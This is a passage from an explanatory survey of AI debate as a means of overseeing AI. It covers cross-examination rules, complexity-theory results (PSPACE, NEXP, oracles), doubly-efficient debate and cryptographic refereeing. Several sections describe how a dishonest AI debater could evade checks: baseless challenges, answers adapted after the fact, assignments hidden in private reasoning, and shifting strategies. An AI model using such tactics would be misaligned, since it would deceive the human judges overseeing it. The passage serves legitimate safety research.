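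The evidence that the rules worked in practice is thin. Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and seemed promising in several examples, but they report no accuracy figures. The examples are useful for designing rules because they show how an honest debater could win. However, the same people invented the dishonest strategies and looked for answers to them.

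In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The advertisement asked for people who knew physics well, were skilled at argument and deception, and believed that a dishonest strategy ought to win. Judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. The plan was to start with a few people, fix any flaws in the experiment, and then recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Using outsiders was a better test than the team's own examples, but the advertisement came before the results.

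By December, Barnes and Christiano were listing ambiguity among the problems that rule changes had addressed, and they gave cross-examination as the solution. The following year, Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the problem and that cross-examination was the rule Barnes was most pleased with. Both statements are some evidence that the rule worked, because they come from people who had watched many debates, but neither includes how often a determined dishonest debater still won.

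### Substitutes for copying people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two rules that would give human debaters similar incentives.

The first is backtracking. The debaters discuss beforehand how they would answer questions about their claims. If one of them later gives an answer the other did not expect, the debate goes back to the round the question was about. The debater who answered confirms the answer, and the other may change its moves from that round onwards.

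In the prime-number debate, for example, the honest debater might expect "between 5 and 10" to include 5 and object to the addition. If the dishonest debater later says that the range starts after 5, the debaters return to the earlier round with that meaning fixed, and the honest debater objects to the second count instead. If a debate ends without backtracking, each debater has correctly predicted every answer that mattered, so neither has gained by changing a meaning.

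Backtracking relies on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep giving unexpected answers and send the debate back each time. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, the game could take exponentially long. They accept this because the human debates were meant to test the rules for AI systems, and copying a model's context doesn't require its cooperation.

The second proposal requires less trust. Each debater has a partner who leaves the room before the debate begins. The debaters may write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both of them can see but the judge can't. If the questioner suspects that the answerer has adapted an answer to what happened later in the debate, the questioner can issue a challenge:

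1. The answerer's partner comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the text in question, and answers the same question.
2. The questioner's partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers without knowing who gave which.
3. The questioner's partner guesses which answer came from the answerer's partner. If the guess is right, the questioner's team wins.

If the answerer was honest, the two answers should look alike and the guess should be no better than chance. If the answerer adapted its answer, that answer should fit the later debate suspiciously well, which gives the questioner's partner an advantage. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method and expected it to need more work.

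Commenters on the post soon found ways to exploit the rules. The simplest is to challenge for no reason. A random guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team that expects to lose should always challenge. If it has a 20% chance of convincing the judge, challenging raises its chance of winning to 50%, even if a wrong guess means losing immediately. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and said that a baseless challenge should have almost no chance of winning. The rules also did not say what should happen if the two answers were identical.

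A challenge also gives information to the team that makes it, because the questioner's partner reads the whole debate while the answerer's partner reads only part of it. A debater whose own claims have two conflicting meanings could therefore challenge early so that the partner learns which meaning to defend and can give the convenient answer if the other team asks. Allowing only one challenge per debate would create a different problem, because the dishonest team could use it up immediately.

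One commenter proposed a simpler version with yes-or-no questions. The answerer and their partner reply separately, and the questioner wins if the replies differ. The questioner's partner stays out of the room and learns nothing, so the other team can still issue a challenge later. But a questioner could ask something obscure and irrelevant, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, and hope that two honest people disagree.

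Dishonest partners could also agree in advance to say "yes" to everything. A second commenter suggested reversing the question at random for one of them, so that one hears "Is it a dog?" and the other "Is it not a dog?" The first commenter thought the questioner could exploit the habit anyway, by phrasing the question so that a "yes" would help the questioner's argument.

Yes-or-no questions also reveal less. The second commenter compared the dishonest debater to someone in a guessing game who changes the secret word whenever the other player gets close. If the partner has to name the word from the notes, the only safe strategy is to have written one down. Asking the partner only whether the notes contain a word is a weaker test, because a "yes" doesn't show that one was written down.

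Another commenter pointed out that the answerer's partner might predict how the debate would go and give the answer that suited that prediction. A saved copy of a model could try this too, but the honest debater can usually hear the copy's answer before deciding which step to attack. If the copy predicts an attack on the first step and answers accordingly, the honest debater has a reason to attack the second instead. In the team version, the questioner chooses a line of attack before the challenge, so a correct prediction helps the dishonest team.

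Barnes and Christiano later described a simpler arrangement. When a debater asks about an earlier statement, a teammate of the person who made it comes in, reads the debate only up to that statement, and answers the question. Nobody has to guess who gave which answer, so a losing team can no longer win half the time by issuing a challenge. Debaters also have a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, because their teammates will have nothing else to rely on.

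Honest human teammates may give conflicting answers because poor notes led them to different understandings, and dishonest ones can give matching answers if they agree on their story before the debate. Copies of a model share the same weights and context, so when they disagree about the same question, the only explanation besides dishonesty is chance.

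## What cross-examination adds in complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. To apply it to AI debate, researchers replace the human judge with a fast algorithm and the debaters with players of unlimited ability, then prove which questions the rules would settle correctly. Barnes and colleagues report that, in this idealised setting, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP.

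The judge has to work in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, *n*. If *n* is 100, then *n*² is 10,000, but 2^*n* has 31 digits. The debaters can take either number of steps, but the judge can take only the first.

### Why plain debate reaches PSPACE and no further

Irving and colleagues build the game up one move at a time. A judge working alone can settle the problems in P, which an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If a system proposes a solution and the judge only checks it, the reach grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Now let two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue for "yes" and "no". Alice makes a statement *x*, Bob replies with *y*, and the judge applies a test *H* to the question *q* and both statements. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

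there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = yes.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. For any such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play perfectly.

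PSPACE includes Go with a limit on the number of moves. Alice and Bob can settle whether the first player should win by playing the game, and the judge only has to know the rules and count the score. PSPACE also includes simulating a process for exponentially many steps, as long as a short text can describe its state at any moment. Alice and Bob can narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving the disputed range of steps, as in the prime-counting example, so 100 rounds reduce 2^100 steps to one step that the judge can check.

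Debate can't go beyond PSPACE because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who would win. It tries every possible transcript, backtracking from each to the last move where a player had another option. This takes exponential time, but the computer needs to store only about one transcript at a time, and transcripts have polynomial length because a polynomial-time judge has to read them. The theorem is much older than AI debate. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) traces it to 1981 work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer on two unlimited players arguing before a polynomial-time referee.

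Many changes to the rules do not affect which problems a debate can decide. According to Feigenbaum's survey, the class is still PSPACE if one player moves at random, or if the referee reads only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits of the transcript, provided the players encode their moves suitably. In all these games both players see everything that has happened so far, a condition that cross-examination changes.

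### States too large to describe

The halving method requires Alice to write down the state at the halfway point. Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2^*n* steps whose state is longer than the whole transcript, so Alice, now the dishonest debater, can only give a short description of each state. A huge number of exact states fit each description.

This does little harm on the first move, because the starting state and the claimed final state are both fixed. If the computation can run backwards as well as forwards, exactly one middle state follows from the start and exactly one leads to the claimed end. Since the claimed end is false, these two middle states differ in at least one bit. Bob asks Alice for a bit where they differ. If her answer matches the state that follows from the start, the mistake is in the second half. Otherwise, it is in the first.

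After another move or two, the debate is about an interval whose beginning, middle and end are described only vaguely. Exponentially many versions of the middle state may fit some version of the beginning, and exponentially many may fit some version of the end, even though no version fits both. Bob can't get enough bits to prevent this by asking for more. If a state has a million bits and the transcript has room for ten thousand, he could use the whole debate on one state and still leave 99% of it open. Alice can fill in the rest after seeing which half Bob challenges, as the dishonest debater did with the iceberg's displacement.

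With cross-examination, Bob instead questions a copy of Alice saved at the start of the debate. He might ask, "What is bit 4,071 of the state at step 900,000?" The copy doesn't know which half is under challenge, so its answer can't depend on that. The answers that such copies give more than half the time, one for each bit of each state, make up a single exact history of the computation from the first step to the last. Nobody could write this history down, but Bob can argue as though Alice had.

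The argument then runs as follows:

1. Bob finds a step in this history that breaks the rules of the computation. There must be one, because the history starts correctly and ends with a false result.
2. In each round, Bob challenges the half that contains the bad step, until only that step is left.
3. The judge looks at the few bits that the step involves.
4. If Alice gives the same values as the history, the step is visibly wrong.
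5. If she changes a value, Bob asks several copies from the start of the debate for that bit. At least one will very probably contradict her, and Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

The copies have to be saved at the start of the debate. A copy saved in the third round, as the practical rules allow, has access to which halves Bob chose in the first two rounds and could make up a history to fit those choices.

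### Four clauses

The same freedom appears in a much smaller problem. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and Alice claims that some choice of values makes all four of these clauses true:

- *x* or *y*
- *x* or not *y*
- not *x* or *y*
- not *x* or not *y*

The claim is false, because each choice makes exactly one clause fail.

| Value of *x* | Value of *y* | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
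| true | true | not *x* or not *y* |
| true | false | not *x* or *y* |
| false | true | *x* or not *y* |
| false | false | *x* or *y* |

If Bob has to name a clause before Alice gives any values, she can always pass the judge's check by choosing values that satisfy that clause. For example, she makes both variables true if he names "*x* or *y*" and both false if he names "not *x* or not *y*". The judge sees only the named clause, so has no evidence against her claim that the same values would satisfy the other three.

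Now suppose Bob questions two copies of Alice saved before he named a clause. He asks one whether *x* is true and the other whether *y* is true. All four clauses contain both letters, so his questions don't reveal which clause he has in mind. If the copies answer "true" and "false", Bob names "not *x* or *y*", and the judge can see that it fails.

Alice doesn't need to choose any values beforehand. The copies could make up their answers on the spot, and one row of the table would still describe them. Tossing a coin for each answer wouldn't help her either, because repeating a question would expose inconsistent answers.

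With two letters, Bob could get the same result by making the live Alice state both values at the start. That doesn't work when there are too many letters to list.

### From four clauses to NEXP

NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems where a "yes" has a solution that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A standard example is a formula like the one above but with perhaps 2^100 clauses, each with up to three letters. Such a formula is too long to write out, but a short program can describe it by printing any clause given its number. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every clause. Theorists can translate any problem in NEXP into this form, roughly by letting the letters record both a proposed solution and the computation that checks it, with a clause for each small step.

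With cross-examination, the debaters can settle the question in five moves. This proof is shorter than the argument about states because Bob can go directly to the flaw instead of searching for it by halving.

1. Alice claims that the formula has a satisfying assignment.
2. Bob gives the number of a clause.
3. The judge runs the short program to find out which letters the clause contains.
4. Bob asks separate copies of Alice, saved before move 2, for the value of one letter each. He may put the same question to several copies.
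5. Alice loses if the clause fails on the answers, or if two copies gave different values for the same letter. Otherwise she wins.

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, Alice's copies answer according to it, and she wins whichever clause Bob names. If it has none, any fixed set of answers violates at least one clause, and Bob names that clause. The judge runs one short program and reads a few answers, even though the object in dispute has too many entries for any computer to store.

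Answering at random helps Alice little. Choosing the more likely answer for each letter gives an assignment, so some clause fails on it. Bob names that clause and asks ten copies about each of its letters. Alice escapes only if the copies agree on every letter and all give the less likely answer for at least one. The chance that all ten give the less likely answer for a given letter is at most 1 in 1,024, so with three letters Alice escapes less than 0.3% of the time.

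Bob must ask each saved copy of Alice about only one letter. If he read the whole clause to one copy, it could choose values to satisfy that clause, just as Alice could without cross-examination. Keeping the copy from seeing the later debate is therefore not enough, because it could learn from the question which clause Bob is checking.

NEXP contains PSPACE, and Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser remark in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that most theorists believe NEXP is strictly larger. No one had proved this when they wrote. If the two classes were equal, cross-examination would not add to the problems that debate can settle in principle, though Bob's method of finding the flaw would still work.

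### Writing the answers down instead

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate the judge has to read. They use the name cross-examination for a related technique that involves no copies. Alice writes out every intermediate value of a computation, and Bob points to one that does not follow from the two earlier values it depends on. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and those three values. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, that comes to 23 bits, 20 of them for the pointer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge reads never has to grow faster than the logarithm of the question's length.

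Alice can't adapt her values to Bob's choice here because she has already written them down. This requires a transcript with a million entries, one for each gate. A transcript with 2^100 entries would be impossible to write, so with transcripts of practical length, the technique reduces the judge's work but doesn't take debate beyond PSPACE. Saved copies also prevent Alice from adapting values that nobody has written down.

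### Players who forget

Complexity theorists had studied something very like cross-examination 25 years before Barnes's team proposed it. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied how the range of problems a game can decide changes when the players have incomplete information or "imperfect recall", which means they have to move without remembering everything they have seen and done. The referee passes messages between the players and decides how much to tell each of them.

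Feigenbaum's later survey gives the class of problems that each kind of game can decide. If both players see everything, the class is PSPACE. If some moves are hidden but both players remember what they have seen and done, a game with polynomially many rounds can decide everything in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If only the player arguing for "yes" forgets, the class is exactly NEXP. If only the player arguing for "no" forgets, it is coNEXP, which contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" swapped.

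A forgetful player can't adjust its next answer to fit its last one, and neither can a fresh saved copy, so the referee can use one answer to test another. Hiding Bob's moves from a single witness who remembered all the earlier questions would not make this test possible, because that witness could keep its answers consistent while working out what Bob was after.

If only Alice's copies can be questioned and they give fixed answers, the debate can decide nothing beyond NEXP. A machine that is allowed to guess could guess her entire table of answers and then check every line of attack open to Bob in exponential time. But the 2019 rules let each debater question the other, and for games in which both players forget, Feigenbaum reports only an almost exact classification.

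### Provers who cooperate

Cross-examination also resembles a multi-prover proof, in which a judge questions several powerful provers who can't communicate with each other. Fortnow and colleagues compare the provers to two suspects in a bank robbery. If the suspects are innocent, they can make a better case by telling matching stories in separate rooms than by telling one story together.

Separate provers are provably as useful to a judge as one prover whose answers are all fixed in advance. Because provers might adapt their answers, the judge uses a large group of them, puts each question to a new random selection from the group, and rejects the proof unless everyone selected gives the same answer. Provers who want to depart from the group's usual answer can't tell who else will hear the question, so they will almost certainly disagree with someone who does. This is much like asking ten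 copies of a debater the same question.

In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that multi-prover proofs can verify exactly the problems in NEXP, a theorem usually written MIP = NEXP. Two provers are enough. Unlike debaters, the provers all want the judge to accept, so none of them will point out a bad clause.

Without an opponent, the judge has to find the error alone. Checking clauses at random would almost certainly miss it, since an assignment might satisfy all but one of 2^100. Babai, Fortnow and Lund therefore had the judge translate logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions also have values when *x* is 3 or 7, which have no logical meaning but give the judge more points to check. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so they nearly always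 differ at a random point, and something similar holds for more complicated polynomials. In this form, one false clause causes disagreement almost everywhere, so a random check will nearly always detect it.

### When human judgement is part of the problem

The translation works only if the judge can see the formula it is translating. Many questions for AI debate depend on human judgement, such as whether a summary is fair or a plan is acceptable. People can answer these questions, but nobody can write out their judgement as a formula. Complexity theorists model this with an oracle, a black box that everyone in the game can consult. A result relativises if it remains true whatever oracle they add.

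MIP = NEXP doesn't relativise, meaning that it can fail when the judge and provers have access to an oracle. The algebra in its proof would require the judge to query the oracle on inputs such as 3 or 7, but the oracle accepts only true or false. For example, a human reviewer acting as the oracle can say whether a document is acceptable with a certain paragraph (true) or without it (false), but can't say whether it is acceptable when the paragraph's value is 7.

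Fortnow and colleagues proved that no other technique can extend the theorem to every oracle. They used a question such as whether the oracle answers "yes" to every string of a given length. Suppose provers claim that a reviewer would approve all of 2^20 documents (about a million), but the reviewer would reject one. A judge with time to submit 20 documents has a 0.002% chance of picking that one. The provers know which one it is, but they have no reason to mention it. For longer strings, the chance soon becomes negligible, however the judge questions the provers.

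In a debate, Bob names the document. The judge submits it to the reviewer, who rejects it, and Alice loses. This takes one move and one consultation, and it doesn't matter how the reviewer reaches a decision.

The proofs for debate relativise for the same reason. In the PSPACE proof, Alice and Bob take turns choosing values and the judge applies a test at the end, which the judge can still do if the test involves asking a person. In the NEXP proof, the short program that prints the clauses may consult the oracle, and Bob still only has to name the clause that fails. An exponential-time computation could compose an exponentially long question for the oracle, which the judge couldn't read or submit. The result therefore covers only questions of polynomial length, but people can't answer longer ones anyway.

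| Who argues | Reach without an oracle | Does this hold with any oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| One prover, questioned by a judge who uses random numbers | PSPACE | No |
| Two competing debaters with a public transcript | PSPACE | Yes |
| Cooperating provers who can't communicate | NEXP | No |
| Two competing debaters with cross-examination | At least NEXP | Yes, if the judge can read the questions to the oracle |

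An oracle is an idealised model of a person, because it always gives the same answer to the same question and isn't affected by flattery or fatigue. The results with an oracle therefore show that debate doesn't require knowing how people reach their judgements, but not that it works when those judgements are biased or changeable.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs give the debaters unlimited computing power. Bob has to find one bad clause among 2^100, and an honest Alice has to find a satisfying assignment. Irving and colleagues therefore call the complexity results analogies, and they do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. Later work limits the debaters' computing power.

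Honest copies also have to coordinate. The clause "*x* or *y*" has three satisfying assignments. If one copy is using "*x* false, *y* true" when Bob asks about *x*, and another is using "*x* true, *y* false" when he asks about *y*, both will say "false" and Alice will lose although her claim is true. The copies need a shared rule, such as always using the assignment that comes first in alphabetical order. Fortnow and colleagues note that finding that assignment may take even more computing power than NEXP provides. A similar problem could arise in ordinary language when a true claim has several good explanations and each copy starts giving a different one.

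Another assumption is that each debater knows what the other's copies would say. In the four-clause game, Bob can find out by asking two questions. With 2^100 clauses, he would run out of time long before his questions led him to the bad clause, so he has to know the answers already. For this knowledge, Barnes and colleagues rely on the two debaters being copies of one model.

*Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) gives an idea of how much such knowledge helps. It imagines a voter who questions a Democrat and a Republican in private, after the Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book. The voter has two questions for the Democrat but asks only one, chosen at random. She then asks the Republican what the Democrat would have said to both. If the Republican misreports the Democrat's answers, she will notice at least half the time. With one round of questions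 and no copying, the voter can decide problems in NEXP. In a smaller version, with short answers and few random choices, she can decide problems in NP. If both politicians can choose their strategies at random, so that the stolen book no longer gives the Democrat's exact answers, the smaller version only covers problems in P, which the voter could have decided alone.

The kind of randomness also matters for saved copies. If every copy tosses its own coins, Bob can still work out the most common answers and attack those, as in the calculation above. But if Alice picks an assignment at random before the copies are saved, in private reasoning that Bob can't see, all her copies will give matching answers from an assignment he doesn't know. If that assignment fails only one clause in 2^100, and a different one each time she picks, he has almost no chance of naming the failed clause. A debater's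 opponent would therefore have to be able to read its private reasoning, even if the judge never does.

The proofs assume perfect play in a zero-sum game. If Bob gained anything from Alice's success, he could name a harmless clause, and the game would be no better than one with cooperating provers.

Perfect play may also be hard to define. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of each other, teammates must make the same move or lose, and no team can agree on a move in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other learns to play paper, but teammates who choose at random fail to match two times out of three.

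A debater defending a false formula is in a similar position. Once its copies settle on an assignment, the opponent learns which clause to name, so the debater does better by switching to another assignment, which the opponent must then learn to refute. A debater defending a true formula has no reason to switch, because a satisfying assignment wins against every clause. The proof thus gives honest debaters a stable strategy, but their dishonest opponents could keep changing theirs during training. An honest debater that adapts slowly would then lose to new forms of arguments it had already learned to beat.

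## Checking one step of a very long argument

The proof that cross-examination reaches NEXP gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras instead limit the honest debater to polynomial time, while its dishonest opponent has no time limit. Debate is "doubly efficient" if the honest debater can win with about as much work as doing the task properly would take, and the judge can decide with far less.

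The motivating case is a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma in a law or contract can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, and checking a passage takes human judgement. But paying experts to read a whole contract for each training signal would cost far too much. The aim is for people to check a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

The task is a list of instructions in ordinary language, some of which require human judgement. The debaters predict what people would say, and only the judge consults real people. After training, the debate continues without any people, and users trust the first debater's answer as long as the second raises no objection. The theorems cover only tasks that people could check in full if they had the time.

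### Alice writes, Bob points

The simplest version uses the written record from the previous section. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one line he says is wrong, and the judge checks only whether that line follows from the earlier lines it depends on. Alice wins if it does, and Bob wins if it doesn't.

Suppose Alice claims that none of the 1,000 clauses in a contract conflicts with the client's instructions. For each clause she writes a verdict and a running count of conflicts, which makes 2,000 lines. But clause 612 does conflict. If Alice wrote "no conflict", Bob points to that line and the judge asks a person about clause 612. If she wrote "conflict" but left the count at zero, Bob points to the count and the judge only has to check the addition.

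As in the earlier proofs, a record that ends in a false answer always contains such a line. Bob does the review himself and names the first line where Alice's record differs from his. If Alice passed clause 612, every later count is also too low, but each one follows correctly from the line before, so Bob would lose by naming any of them.

Theorem 5.3 of the paper gives how many steps the debater and judge need, ignoring constant factors. If the task takes *T* steps and each question to a person is at most *l* bits long, an honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps and the judge needs about *l* log *T*. The protocol uses at most one human judgement, however long the task is.

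Theorem 5.1 covers debate without cross-examination, where Alice gives the computation's state at the halfway point and Bob picks the faulty half, as in the earlier proofs. The judge has to check every state Alice wrote down, which takes about *S* log *T* steps, where *S* is the memory the computation uses. For a task with a million steps, a million bits of memory and questions of 1,000 bits, the judge needs about 20 million steps, compared with 20,000 with cross-examination.

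In the paper, cross-examination means that the debaters and the judge may question independent copies of either debater that can't communicate with each other, and that the judge may read selected parts of the transcript instead of all of it. To get an independent copy of a language model, the questioner can run the model several times or, with less computation, query it with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. The questioner can remove all of those messages when the answer should not depend on the debate, but has to leave a claim in to ask what Alice meant by it.

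The protocol behind Theorem 5.3 uses only the second part, so nobody questions a copy.

### When people disagree about a step

Human judgement is seldom as definite as the contract example assumes. Suppose a review covers 100 borderline studies, and for each one, half of all readers would say it has a serious flaw. Alice could exclude only the studies that go against her conclusion. Bob could not call any single exclusion wrong, because half of readers would agree with it, but together the exclusions would decide the result.

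The paper's second protocol takes this choice away from her. At each step that depends on judgement:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would answer "yes".
2. A copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, she records "yes". Otherwise she records "no".
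4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that the probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks people the question many times. Alice wins if the share who answer "yes" is close to the probability she stated; otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's last line is the verdict.

The copies make the coin toss fair. Suppose Alice's copy supplies 0.70 and Bob's supplies 0.55. The sum is 1.25, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.25. If Bob's number is truly random, so is the result, whatever Alice's copy chose. But if Alice could see 0.55 first, she could pick her own number to produce any result. An outside source of random numbers would work as well, and the team used one when it checked a version of the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. So the copies are a convenience here too, and neither protocol depends on asking a copy what a claim meant.

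Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate the protocol with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher's plan is to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and then run a specified statistical analysis. Alice carries out the plan and quotes enough from each study to justify her decisions. Suppose she excludes one study, estimating a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it, and Bob stops the debate. If about three quarters of the raters see the flaw, Alice wins. She loses if only half see it or if nearly all do, because she has to predict their answers accurately.

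In a variant, the researcher supplies only the question, so Alice also writes the plan and an argument for it. Checking that argument becomes the first part of the task.

Alice can still be slightly wrong at every step without losing, because no sample of raters measures a probability exactly. Over a million steps, small errors could add up to a false conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a limit on sensitivity, *K*. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most *K* times that amount.

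Whether a task meets this condition depends on how it combines the judgements. Suppose a plan goes ahead only if all of 1,000 reviewers approve, each with probability 0.999. It goes ahead 37% of the time. If each probability falls to 0.998, it goes ahead only 14% of the time. A shift of 0.001 has lowered the plan's chance by 23 percentage points, so *K* is at least 230. The same shift would hardly affect a majority vote among 1,000 reviewers who each approve with probability 0.9.

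| | Halving, without cross-examination | Written record, definite judgements | Written record, uncertain judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | *T* log *T* | *T* log *T* | *K*²*T* log *T* |
| Judge's work | *S* log *T* | *l* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* |
| Human judgements | constant | constant | *K*² |

The number of human judgements in the last column doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it is large. Even with *K* at 1, the lowest value of interest, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Those constants are not optimized, but the proof still requires the judge to measure how the answers split to within about 1/600, which takes hundreds of thousands of answers when opinion is evenly divided. The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and more often if the debate is repeated and the majority result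 taken. A practical version would have to accept a much wider margin of error, so it would only suit tasks that tolerate larger errors.

The debaters also have to predict human answers about as precisely as the judge measures them. If most people are wrong about a question, Alice wins by predicting their mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge is reliably wrong about some questions.

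### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count only the bits that the judge reads, from either the question or the transcript. They call the smallest number that suffices the debate query complexity of a problem. They prove the logarithmic limit mentioned earlier by applying Alice's written record to the judge's own reasoning:

1. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate. Normally the judge would now read all of it and run an algorithm to pick the winner.
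2. Alice carries out that algorithm herself. She treats it as a circuit of *m* logic gates and writes down the output of every gate, ending with a verdict in her favour.
3. Bob names a faulty gate, and the judge checks it by reading log₂ *m* + 3 bits: the gate's number, its output and its two inputs.

An algorithm that runs in polynomial time needs only polynomially many gates, so the logarithm of *m* is at most a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the question's length. The first debate is used to answer the question, and the second to decide who won the first. A third debate of the same kind would not reduce the count further.

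The judge also has to read a minimum number of bits. If she reads *q* bits, choosing each one based on those she has already read, there are fewer than 2^*q* places she might ever look. With 19 bits that is about half a million places, so she can't take account of every bit in a question a million bits long. If every bit of the question can matter, she needs at least 20, and choosing them at random would lower this minimum by no more than three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' claim that "around 20 queries" are enough for a question of this length, whatever its difficulty, is too optimistic in general. If the judge's algorithm takes *n*² gates, their formula gives 43 bits, which is still a tiny number.

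The result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge's reasoning is a circuit everyone can inspect, which isn't true of a person's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both limits among their open problems. The caffeine protocol is a better guide when the judge is human, because its smallest unit is a question a person can answer.

### Fixing a long record with a short hash

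All of these protocols assume that Alice can't change her record after Bob has named a line. This is easy to ensure when one organisation runs the debate and keeps the transcript. If Alice runs on someone else's computers, and her record is too long to send, cryptography can hold her to it.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If Alice publishes the hash of her record, she can't later pass off another version as the original. But the judge would need the whole record to check a single line against the hash.

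A Merkle tree removes that requirement. Suppose the record has four lines. Alice hashes each line to get *h*₁ to *h*₄. She then hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₄. Finally, she hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together and publishes the result, called the root.

To reveal line 3, Alice sends the line along with *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The judge hashes the line to get *h*₃, combines this with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and compares the result with the root. If Alice has altered the line, the two won't match.

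If the record has 2^20 (1,048,576) lines, Alice pairs hashes 20 times to reach the root. Revealing any one line takes 20 extra hashes, one from each level, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If a line averages 100 bytes, the full record is over 100 megabytes. A record a thousand times longer would need only ten more hashes. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes the same procedure for proving what one word of a computer's memory contained at some point in a calculation.

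### Two servers and a referee

Cryptographers use such trees in a scheme much like debate. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum consider a client with a weak computer who sends the same job to several servers. The client is guaranteed the right answer if at least one server is honest. If two servers disagree, there must be a step before which their states matched and after which they differed. A referee, who can be the client, finds that step by comparing hashes of their states, halving the range each time, and then carries out the step to see which server was wrong. A prototype called Quin did this for ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

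The scheme is now used commercially in blockchains, where every calculation on the shared ledger is expensive. *Game of Coding* (2026) explains that someone does the calculation elsewhere and posts the result, which stands unless a challenger disputes it. The blockchain takes part only if there is a dispute, and then it judges just one small step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) names Arbitrum and Optimism as systems that work this way. It adds that updating a Merkle tree at every change to memory is too slow for large machine-learning jobs.

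*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. Hashing an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so the servers save a limited number of checkpoints rather than hashing every training step. If their results differ, they rerun only the stretch where the difference first appears, saving checkpoints more often. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training. Once the dispute is narrowed to one training step, they compare hashes of each operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee may have to carry out one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

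This requires honest servers to get exactly the same result, which different graphics chips often don't. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Arun and colleagues rewrote common operations to fix the order. For a model with a billion parameters, this added around 60% to the running time on one chip, but 374% to the training time on a smaller chip. The client also pays for at least two servers. A cryptographic proof could show that a single server did the work correctly, but it would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself.

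Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, accept small differences instead. They measured how much each operation's result varies between chips and let a challenger object only to larger deviations. In normal use, this adds 0.3% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model. As with Alice's slightly wrong probabilities, many permitted errors could add up to a wrong answer. The debate theorem assumes that they don't, whereas Yao and colleagues tested this by attacking their own system. With thresholds based on their measurements, no attack changed the model's answer undetected. With looser thresholds based on worst-case rounding errors, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded. The stricter thresholds require a committee with an honest majority to settle the last step.

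A referee can also use competing parties when there is no agreed program to rerun. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) imagine a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where each true answer requires a costly laboratory experiment. Two provers report the true answers for a sample of proteins. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher does the experiment for one disputed protein and accepts all the other answers from the prover who was right. One experiment is enough because, as in debate, at least one prover is honest throughout. Detecting very small differences in accuracy may take the provers exponential time.

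### Random checks without an opponent

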